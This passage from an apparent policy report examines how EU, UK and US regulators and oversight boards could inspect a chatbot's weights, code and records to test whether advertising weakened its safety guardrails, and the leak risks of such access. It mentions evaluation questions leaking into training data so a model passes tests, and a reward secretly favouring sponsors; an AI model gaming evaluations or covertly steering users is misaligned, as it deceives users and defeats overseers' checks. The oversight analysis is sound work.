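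These powers suit a system prompt or a safety filter better than the power to evaluate models does, because prompts and filters are part of the product. It is less certain that these powers cover source code. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, regulators can get access to source code and full training data only for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment and credit scoring but not ordinary chat. Even for high-risk systems, a regulator can see the source code only if other checks have proved insufficient. A chatbot company could argue that a general right of access to its system cannot go further than this rule. The AI Office could answer that it cannot assess a system without seeing how it works. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

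### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and puts its heaviest duties on the largest. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

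Advertising falls within the purpose of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to consumer protection, minors, public health and users' mental well-being, among other things. It must consider how its systems for selecting and presenting ads affect those risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds, if necessary by changing its ad systems. OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable repository of its ads, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

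Several articles then let others check the company's work:

- **Article 37** requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company pays the auditor, but must give it access to all relevant data and premises.
- **Article 40** lets the Commission demand data and have the company explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Approved outside researchers can also request data to study systemic risks.
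- **Article 69** allows inspections, during which officials can copy records and ask for explanations of algorithms and business practices.
- **Article 72** lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms, and order the company to keep documents.

None of the four mentions weights. The Commission could reasonably treat an answer model as an algorithm that nobody can examine properly without its weights, but OpenAI could reply that an explanation and test results are enough.

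The Commission has used some of these powers against X. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommendation algorithms and recent changes to them, and ordered it to preserve documents about future changes for the rest of the year. A year later it ordered X to keep documents about Grok, the chatbot built into the platform. That case was about sexualised images and other illegal content, not ads, but the same kind of order would preserve the history of ChatGPT's filter settings.

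How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is disputed. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument failed, the DSA might cover an answer about loans when ChatGPT searched the web for lenders, but not when it answered from its weights alone.

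The "search engine" label also matters because two of the DSA's advertising bans apply to online platforms but not to search engines. Platforms may not use sensitive personal data, such as health data, to target ads through profiling, and they may not show minors any ads based on profiling. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two. If the Commission adopted that view, two of OpenAI's voluntary guardrails on ad placement would have counterparts in law.

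### The United Kingdom

British regulators have broad powers to examine algorithms, but these powers do not apply neatly to chatbots with ads. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to provide information, run a test or let officials remotely watch its algorithms working. It can also interview staff, audit the company and appoint an expert to report on it. The Act does not name weights as something Ofcom can demand, but it does not exclude them if Ofcom needs them for its online safety work.

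The Act, which was not written with chatbots in mind, covers search services and services on which users share content with one another. In November 2024 Ofcom said that a chatbot can count as a search service if it searches several websites or databases, but that one that only converses with its user may fall outside the Act. The Act's main duties cover illegal content and content harmful to children, and its definition of search content excludes paid ads. A separate duty covers fraudulent ads on the largest services, but it would not apply to an ad just for promoting a licensed payday lender.

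In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. These rules could apply to a chatbot that encouraged suicide, whatever caused it to do so, but not to one that recommended an expensive but lawful loan.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a more suitable power under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it require a firm to perform a test or vary its usual conduct for some users. It could order a chatbot company to switch off the ad system for a random group of free users and compare the answers they receive with everyone else's. Outside testers would need the company's cooperation to make that comparison reliably.

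However, this power is part of a regime for firms with "strategic market status", which means entrenched power in a digital market. The CMA gave Google that status in general search in October 2025. The decision covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, and does not apply to OpenAI.

The CMA can enforce ordinary consumer law against any trader and impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover. That law bans using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that the trader paid for the promotion. A chatbot answer that secretly favoured a sponsor would be very similar. In these cases the CMA can demand documents, but it has no equally explicit power to order an experiment.

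### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has two main ways to compel answers. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file written reports, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, which is close to the subject of advertising and guardrails. But it sent the orders before ChatGPT had ads, and the reports are the companies' own accounts.

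If the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can require documents, physical items, written answers and testimony. The statute does not name weights, but its terms are arguably broad enough to include them. The FTC's remedies have already applied to weights, since it has required companies, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021, to delete models trained on improperly obtained data.

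The FTC has also punished a company for putting advertising ahead of a safety promise. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them for targeting. It paid a $150 million penalty in 2022. The FTC could use records to show how Twitter handled the data, but it would need more technical evidence to prove that ads had influenced a chatbot's answers.

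A multistate investigation of OpenAI is the closest any authority has come to using its powers to check whether advertising overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition that The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) puts at 42 attorneys general. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, lists advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, minors and older people, deep learning models and internal policies among the subjects. Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* adds sycophancy, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

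The state attorneys general's subpoena covers both OpenAI's ad business and a guardrail that OpenAI has admitted failed in 2025. The attorneys general could use the documents to find out whether the two are connected, though nobody has reported that they suspect advertising overrode the guardrail. The subpoena reportedly demands documents and information, not the weights. OpenAI confirmed the subpoena and promised to "engage constructively", according to the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

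A lawsuit could give a state more access. HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the newspaper's experts searched the company's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. A state could similarly ask for reward definitions or checkpoints, and a judge would decide whether the case required them.

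State laws written specifically for AI are less useful here. Two California laws have been in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so harm to borrowers spread over thousands of separate conversations would not count. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws gives an agency a general right to inspect weights.

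New York City may go further. On 5 October 2026, its council held a hearing on ten proposed measures, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta face 10 proposed NYC AI bills*. One would ban the sale or use of an AI model in the city unless a third party had validated it and a human could shut it down. Validators would assess safety, accuracy and data handling, among other things, and penalties would reach $25,000 per instance. The developer could hire and pay the validator, who would have to disclose any financial interest.

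The draft's list of subjects does not include advertising, and a company could loosen the filter around a model after the model passed validation. Another draft might be more useful because it would let any person complain to the city's consumer protection department, which would have to investigate unless the complaint was frivolous, false or a duplicate. The complainant would receive at least 25% of whatever the city recovered, which would give employees who knew about a hidden advertising objective a financial reason to report it.

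### How the powers compare

The table shows how far each power reaches and how authorities had used it by early December 2026.

| Power | Status | Weights | Code and records | Advertising within its purpose | Used to check ads against guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | In force | Yes, explicitly | Yes, for the model | Only through systemic risk or a breach of the model rules | No; information requests on other subjects |
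| EU AI Act, products | In force | Unclear | Records yes; source code disputed | Only if the ads involve a banned practice or another breach | No known use |
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT designated; added duties from January 2027 | Not named; arguable | Yes | Yes, explicitly | Not on ChatGPT; used for X's algorithms |
| UK, Ofcom | In force; covers some chatbots | Not named; possible | Yes | Mostly no | No known use |
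| UK, CMA tests | In force for firms with strategic market status | Not named; tests may suffice | Yes | Yes, where it affects competition or users in that market | No known use on a chatbot |
| UK, CMA consumer law | In force | Not named | Records yes | Yes, if misleading or unfair | No known use on a chatbot |
| US, FTC | In force | Not named; arguable | Yes | Yes, if deceptive or unfair | Partly; 2025 orders on engagement and harm |
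| US, state attorneys general | In force; varies by state | Not named; arguable | Yes | Yes, if deceptive or unfair | Closest so far; June 2026 subpoena |
| California SB 53 and SB 243 | In force | No | Published plans and reports | No | No |
| New York City validation bill | Proposed | Not named | Depends on rules not yet written | Not listed | Not applicable |

### Whether the law covers a guardrail weakened for revenue

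A company could accept that a regulator may inspect weights in some cases but argue that an advertising case is not one of them. Under the AI Act, the dispute would be about the meaning of systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and that significantly affects the EU because of the models' reach or the large-scale harm they could do.

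One argument for including advertising is that it could affect many people. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function in the EU asks about borrowing in a given month. If the share who hear about an expensive loan rises from 5% to 18%, about 20,700 more people a month would hear about one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks. This includes influence that people cannot reasonably detect, according to the code of practice that OpenAI and others signed.

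The company could object that such a risk is not specific to advanced models, because it comes from how the company makes money and not from what its model can do. A sponsored prompt can bias a much weaker chatbot, and a dishonest human adviser poses the same risk. This objection is strong when a chatbot merely favours a sponsor's blender, but weaker when the model infers from a long conversation that someone is desperate and adapts its sales pitch, because that takes considerable skill with language.

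The Commission could avoid this dispute by relying on its other ground for an evaluation, checking compliance. If it had reason to think that a provider had left an advertising objective out of its documentation, it could examine the model without proving a systemic risk. But a provider that recorded the objective honestly would have met its duty to document it, however bad the effect on users.

The Act also bans some practices whether or not the model poses a systemic risk. A system may not exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion was not the aim. A chatbot that had learned to push payday loans on tenants behind on their rent might well break it. But a recital says that lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves,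 so the regulator would have to prove more than a benefit to the sponsor.

This argument is weaker under the DSA, which requires a company to examine how its ad systems affect the risks of its service. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had breached the DSA by failing to assess how features such as infinite scroll could harm users' well-being. It thus treated a design that keeps people engaged as a risk in itself. From January 2027 it could ask whether a company had assessed the same risk in a chatbot whose reward favoured long sessions, if the designation covers those conversations.

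Consumer law, by contrast, depends largely on what the company has promised. In the United States, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. OpenAI's promise of answer independence is a clear claim about something that matters to consumers. If advertising had shaped the reward used to train the model, the FTC or a state could argue that the claim was false, even if no user was harmed.

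The same approach gives much weaker protection where a company has promised little. OpenAI's promise about minors, for instance, does not cover a teenager whom its age prediction misclassifies as an adult. If a company never advertised a guardrail, the FTC would have to show that weakening it was unfair. That requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Borrowers cannot avoid a bias they cannot see, and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. The company would argue that ads pay for a free service, but the FTC could reply that the service could carry labelled ads without biased answers.

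A regulator can start requesting information before these arguments are settled. American courts generally enforce an agency's demand for documents if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the documents are reasonably relevant. The Commission must meet a lower legal threshold to request information than to conduct an evaluation. The legal uncertainty is therefore a greater obstacle to getting the weights than to getting the records. A regulator could first demand the launch reviews and reward definitions, then use anything suspicious in them to justify asking for the checkpoints.

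## Could a platform oversight board do the inspecting?

A company could set up an independent board and agree by contract to show it the weights, code and records, without waiting for a regulator to demand access. Hitzig proposed binding oversight of this general kind, and Meta's Oversight Board is the main precedent.

### What Meta's Board can decide

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, while facing widespread anger over its handling of users' data and of hate speech in Myanmar. The Board selected its first cases in October 2020. According to its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust and cannot take back money already committed over a decision it dislikes. Rusbridger told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in 2021 that members serve three-year terms, renewable twice,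 and that the trust decides whether to reappoint them.

The Oversight Board hears only a tiny share of the cases users send it. Users had submitted about 524,000 cases by the end of June 2021, and the Board had issued 17 decisions by that October. Five years later, it had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Board members Yoshino and Lemos.

The Oversight Board's decisions on whether a post stays up or comes down bind Meta. Meta must respond publicly to the board's recommendations on anything wider, such as a rule or an algorithm, but it doesn't have to follow them. Even the binding decisions depend on Meta's consent. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes them as rulings that "technically bind no one", from a body without formal legal authority.

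The Board turned to AI in 2026. After its July study of chatbots and political speech, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research on how platforms should use language models to moderate posts. The Board needed nobody's permission for the July study, because any paying customer can send prompts to a model, but it would need permission to do formal work for an AI company. Quartz reported in May that the Board had sought such work but Meta had not moved forward with it. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that in December 2025 the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, had described its talks with AI companies as "really preliminary".

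### What Meta told its Board

The Oversight Board depends heavily on Meta for the facts of a case, many of which it gets by sending the company questions. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board reported that it asked 46 questions, and that Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The questions Facebook did not fully answer included how the News Feed affected the visibility of Trump's posts, whether the company had studied the role of such design choices in the events of 6 January, and whether suspending an account affects advertisers' ability to target its followers.

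Facebook withheld information for reasons including technical difficulty, lawyer-client privilege and privacy. It also argued that some of the information was "not reasonably required" for the decision. This last reason would be especially troublesome in an inspection of chatbot advertising, because it lets the company judge what its inspector needs to know.

Facebook fully answered 130 of the 156 questions it received about decisions published by the end of June 2021, partly answered 12 and declined 14. Those totals should include the Trump case, which would then account for half of the refusals. Facebook refused about 15% of the questions in that case and 6% of the rest. One case proves little, but a platform can evidently answer most questions and still refuse questions about ranking and advertising, the two subjects that matter most here.

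A board can more easily detect a company's refusal to answer a question than information the company leaves out. Facebook's referral of the Trump case did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave posts by selected users extra review before Facebook removed them. The Board learned of it only by asking whether Trump's accounts had gone through the ordinary process. Facebook then said that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions", a phrase it later admitted could mislead.

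In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents about cross-check that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed. The Board concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Facebook agreed to share the documents the newspaper had described with the Board and asked it to review the programme.

### The cross-check review as a precedent

The review that followed is the closest precedent for inspecting whether business interests had overridden a platform's safety rules. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes how the program worked. If someone on the main cross-check list posted material that a first review found to break the rules, the post stayed up through as many as four further reviews. These took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited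 222 days. Meta said that posts get most of their views when they are new.

Advertising spending was one factor that could put an account on the list. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it removed a post by mistake. It told the Board that "in the current business landscape" it generally considered avoiding mistaken removals more important than limiting views of harmful posts.

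Meta had a reason for the extra review, because it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day and even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes. The review found that between 30% and 90% of the listed users' posts, depending on the period, were within the rules. It protected a good deal of legitimate speech, but in the worst period about 70% of the posts it kept up broke the rules.

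The Board found that Meta's cross-check programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to advance human rights, which Meta had claimed was its purpose. The Board based this finding on documents, briefings and written answers, which supports the view that an inspector of chatbot advertising should start with the records. But Meta did not show that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so the Board could not measure how many wrong decisions the commercial preference had caused.

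The Board also owed much of its access to a whistleblower. Although Meta had asked for the review, it fully answered only 58 of the Board's 74 questions, answered 11 in part and left five unanswered. Some answers took months, and a chatbot company might have replaced the model by then.

### What board members ask of AI companies

In his 2021 evidence, Rusbridger said that the Board would at some point "ask to see the algorithm, whatever that means", and that members might not understand it. He wanted more technologists on the Board, or technical advice from people independent of Facebook. Kate Klonick, a law professor who had studied the Board's creation from inside the company, told the same committee that its first members were chosen more for experience in building institutions than for deep technical knowledge.

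Rusbridger nevertheless wanted to know whether Facebook's algorithms rewarded emotional and polarising posts because these were more addictive, as people had told him. He said the Board had a responsibility to understand the metrics that went into the machines. For a chatbot, that would mean examining the reward used to train it and the measures used to decide whether to launch it.

Board members have since asked for less technical access than he did. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) called for companies to consult outside experts, with "transparent data sharing" and safeguards for independence. They wanted users to be able to object to a chatbot's harmful or false answers, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. They did not specify which data companies should share and did not ask for weights or code.

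Yoshino and Lemos did not ask for them either. They wrote that much had been said about open-source code and that "what we need here is open-source governance", by which they meant published decisions and clear accounts of how a board reaches them. Their proposed board would have members with fixed terms, removable only for cause, and would judge the company against standards it could not change for its own convenience. They also cited Nossel's 2026 essay on Claude's constitution, in which she objected that it had no enforcement mechanism and did not recognise users' rights.

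These proposals would make an overseer's reasoning visible but would not give the overseer access to the company's system. A board could still publish a clear decision based on an incomplete answer from the company, as happened with cross-check. Citing the Board's members in support of access to a chatbot's weights overstates what they have proposed.

The gap in expertise is probably the easiest to close. The Board already has a data team that measures the effects of its recommendations, and it has tested ten chatbots. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board called for engineers and behavioural scientists to serve alongside the lawyers. But a few engineers on a part-time board could not trace advertising data through a company's training code by themselves.

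### Independence and money

Rusbridger said that when someone warned that a ruling would wreck Facebook's economic model in some country, members replied, "That's not our problem". Members had also removed Facebook staff from an online meeting once their training ended. The founding member who wrote in Just Security acknowledged that Meta had chosen many of the first members but said the Board now recruits its own.

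Klonick offered a less flattering reason why the arrangement had lasted. She said the Board's independence suited Facebook because the Board took over hard decisions that the company did not want to be responsible for. A company may be relieved to let outsiders rule on a former president's account, but it is unlikely to feel the same way about the formula that sets its revenue. Meta's tolerance of the Board on questions of speech is therefore a poor guide to how a company would treat a board that inspected its ads.

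The trust protects money that Meta has already paid in, but Meta decides how much to add. It committed $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022 and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Meta reduced the funding in early 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts. *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) reports, citing the newsletter Platformer, that a later top-up of $13 million will keep the Board running through 2028. Uncertainty about the next payment can matter even if no member fears dismissal over a particular ruling.

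OpenAI could also reasonably hesitate to show ChatGPT's ad system to this Board, however honest its members were. The Board is funded solely by Meta, a competitor that makes most of its money from advertising and has its own chatbot.

### Has Meta ignored its Board?

The strongest evidence for Gizmodo's charge that Meta "routinely ignored and flouted" its Board is from January 2025, when Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its hate speech rules. Meta did not consult the Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. It later asked for advice on the much narrower question of how to extend the replacement for fact-checking to other countries. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reports that critics wondered what the Board was for if Meta could make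 such large changes alone.

The Board replies that Meta has honoured its binding decisions and adopted about 75% of its recommendations in whole or in part. By Meta's own tally, the company had responded to 326 recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Some recommendations have had measurable effects. After Meta accepted that an Iranian protest slogan was political rhetoric and not a death threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the accounts that the Board tracked.

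"Routinely ignored" is therefore an exaggeration. But the 75% is the Board's own count, includes partial adoption, and counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change that costs Meta money. A chatbot company could match that figure while rejecting every recommendation that reduced its ad revenue. A better measure for a board that oversees advertising would be the adoption rate for recommendations that cost the company money, which neither figure provides.

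The Board's binding power also applies to rulings on single posts, which is too narrow for this purpose. The chatbot equivalent would be a ruling on a single answer, which cannot show whether advertising caused a failure. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discussed a related problem in a Lawfare podcast about what an institution that selects its cases and works by precedent can offer AI governance. A board for chatbot ads would need binding authority over rewards, filter thresholds and launches, which Meta has never given its Board over the equivalent parts of Facebook.

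### Trusts and committees inside AI companies

Some AI companies have given oversight bodies more direct power over the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Yoshino and Lemos note that directors it appointed now make up a majority of the board. Directors can normally demand internal records and replace the chief executive, so in principle the trust has far more influence over a reward formula than Meta's Board has over an algorithm.

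Outsiders can see very little of how the trust uses that leverage. Yoshino and Lemos object that its governing agreement is secret, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it. In February 2026, according to the founding member's essay in Just Security, Anthropic largely removed a prominent commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. The trust did not prevent this. The trustees may have agreed with the change, but they have not published a decision.

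OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Its powers come partly from agreements OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model. On safety and security matters, the company must put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. The attorneys general obtained regular meetings with directors and senior staff, and 21 days' notice of changes that might undermine their oversight.

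On paper, this committee has more power to address a guardrail weakened by advertising than any other body discussed here except a regulator. It can seek information from the company and its staff, and block a launch. Its remit would clearly cover a chatbot that had become more likely to encourage a suicidal user. It probably would not cover a chatbot that had begun to favour a sponsor's blender, and an answer that steered a tenant towards a payday loan could be argued either way.

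In November 2025 the committee had four part-time directors and no permanent staff. The Just Security essay points out that its decisions are not public. Members would have to stop a product worth billions of dollars to the company they help to govern, and if they considered doing so and decided against it, nobody outside would know. The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements, which gives the arrangement legal backing that Meta's Board lacks, but they would first have to learn of a breach.

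Purely advisory bodies are weaker still. OpenAI also has a mental health council, which Carozza and Nossel note is "non-binding" and had only one member based outside North America. If a company ignores its advisers, they can do little except resign. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them.

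### A board that hires the inspectors

A board could decide what to investigate, hire technical auditors to inspect the code, and rule on what they find. Meta's Oversight Board came close to this in 2021, when it recommended that an independent entity examine whether Facebook moderated posts in Hebrew and Arabic without bias, including through its automated systems. Facebook promised to carry out the recommendation in full, but the examination still depended on Facebook's agreement.

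Suppose users complain that a chatbot pushes expensive loans. The board would turn the complaint into a testable claim, for example that no ad data had entered the reward since a given date. Auditors would then trace the data, compare checkpoints and replay conversations on the company's premises. They would report to the board, which would hear the company's side and publish a decision. The auditors might find that loan recommendations to tenants had risen by two percentage points because the model had been rewarded for clicks. A board of lawyers, user representatives and specialists in consumer debt could help judge whether the company must withdraw the model, retrain it or merely tell users.

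This arrangement would remove one conflict of interest, because auditors would have to satisfy the board instead of a company that chooses and pays them. Five audits a year at level 2 of the scheme by Brundage and colleagues would cost at least $5 million, a sixth of the annual sum that Meta promised its Board in 2024. If several companies paid into a common fund, as the founding member's essay proposes, none could end the inspections by cutting its own contribution.

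Hiring auditors would not give the board access unless the contract guaranteed it in advance. The company would have to let the board decide which records are relevant, since one of Facebook's grounds for withholding information in the Trump case was that it was "not reasonably required". The company would also need to keep old checkpoints and experiment logs, answer requests within days, and let the board publish its findings without approval. If the company withheld something without a good reason, the board should be free to infer that the material was unfavorable to the company and say so publicly.

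A company could still decline to sign such a contract, or let it lapse after an embarrassing report. A regulator could make that harder by writing the inspections into a settlement. The FTC's privacy and data security orders already often require a company to undergo outside assessments for many years. An auditor who was denied access could then report it to the regulator.

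## What does access put at risk, and can the risk be contained?

An inspector who can study a chatbot's weights, code and records could also leak them, through carelessness or for money, and the harm would depend on what was leaked. Some companies have argued that inspectors don't need this access. While lobbying over the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated but accepted that deeper access makes leaks more likely.

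### What could leak, and who would suffer

Weights are worth stealing because the thief avoids the cost of training a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would still need computers to run the stolen model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need to know the network's design, but it may be possible to work that out from the weights.

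Nobody can undo such a leak, because files are easy to copy and the company could never be sure of finding every copy. The company would also lose control of the guardrails. While a model runs only on its own computers, the company can put filters around it, cut off abusive users and fix weaknesses as they appear. A stolen copy runs without those filters, and its new owner can retrain it to remove the guardrails in the weights. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards". RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and arguably two, involving Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

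Trade secrets in code and records are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable technique, unlike a set of weights, is not confined to a single file. It may appear in code, documents and messages, and employees know it. Some techniques can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In an advertising inspection, the secrets would include the reward definitions, the relevance model and the settings of the placement filter, all of which a competitor could copy. Users could also be harmed, because a lender that knew how the filter recognised hardship could word its context hints to reach people just below the threshold.

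Users' conversations could embarrass or endanger the people who wrote them. Removing names gives limited protection, since people identify themselves by what they write. In 2006 AOL released search records with numbers in place of names, and reporters traced one set to a woman in Georgia. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, over the company's privacy objections.

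Advertisers' bids, budgets and customer lists would interest their rivals. In the earlier auction for the balcony gardener's click, a furniture shop bid $4 and lost to a maker of watering kits, which paid $2.50. If the shop had known its rival's bid and relevance, it could have raised its bid to $4.78. It would still have lost and paid nothing, but the kit maker would have paid $2.99.

The inspector also has to keep the test questions secret from the company. If the company learned them, it could train the chatbot to pass, and a clean report would be worthless. Test questions can also get into the training data by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of Anthropic's training data failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations leaked into that data.

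### How well companies protect weights now

RAND sorts protection for weights into five security levels, according to the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers that a system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
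| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, though the companies' own descriptions suggest some gaps even at that level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that in April 2026 Google DeepMind adopted a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which consists of RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

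Anthropic's current security standard has not covered sophisticated insiders since May 2025, according to the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosure, says the standard also does not cover states with new hacking methods. Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop attackers of that kind.

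Anthropic would like the whole industry to improve its security to RAND's level 4, and its recommendations cover insiders up to and including the chief executive (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Level 5 is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements that companies would have to start on now to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

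To a company's security team, an inspector is one more insider. RAND's main advice about insiders is to let fewer people reach the weights, and to make those people work through software that resists copying. An inspection can follow both rules. The size of the weights also helps, because a company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted outbound rate

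With transfers limited to one megabyte a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to copy, while a table of 10,000 test results would take about a second. The limit does not protect trade secrets, because an inspector can memorise a short reward formula such as R = H + kA − mV. The reward formula and launch records are the best evidence that advertising caused a failure, but they are also some of the hardest material to contain by technical means, so protecting them falls mostly to the law.

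### What confidentiality law protects

In both the EU and the United States, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can therefore show a formula to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement without losing its legal protection. Trade-secret law also does not entitle the company to refuse a regulator's lawful demand, because the EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in force any rule requiring companies to disclose information to public authorities.

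Article 78 of the AI Act binds the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that they strictly need, and keep it secure. They must also delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. In an advertising case, an inspector has to compare this year's filter settings with last year's, which could already have been deleted. The regulator should therefore say at the start that its purpose includes later comparisons.

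In the United States, a federal official who discloses trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year.

American courts have long let a company's opponents inspect its secret code under protective orders, which say who may see the evidence and how. The federal court for northern California publishes a model order for patent cases. The order requires the code to be kept on a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or to other computers. The other side's experts may search the code but not copy it, though they may request paper printouts of limited portions they reasonably need. The code's owner may watch to make sure they record nothing improperly. People who have seen the most sensitive technical material may not work on related patent applications for two years.

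A regulator could adapt most of this for a chatbot's ad system. It could replace the ban on patent work with an agreement that an inspector who has read the relevance model will not work for a rival advertising business for a fixed time.

### When secrecy hides the findings

Confidentiality can also keep the public from learning what went wrong. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights. Six have caveats, which Anthropic redacted, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that the public version doesn't identify which six. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also removed an entire incident. Anthropic had asked its model Claude to review the draft, and Claude's review called the incident one of the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models and said the company could have described it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair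 but still left the incident out.

Secrecy rules also affect employees. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate a hacking incident.

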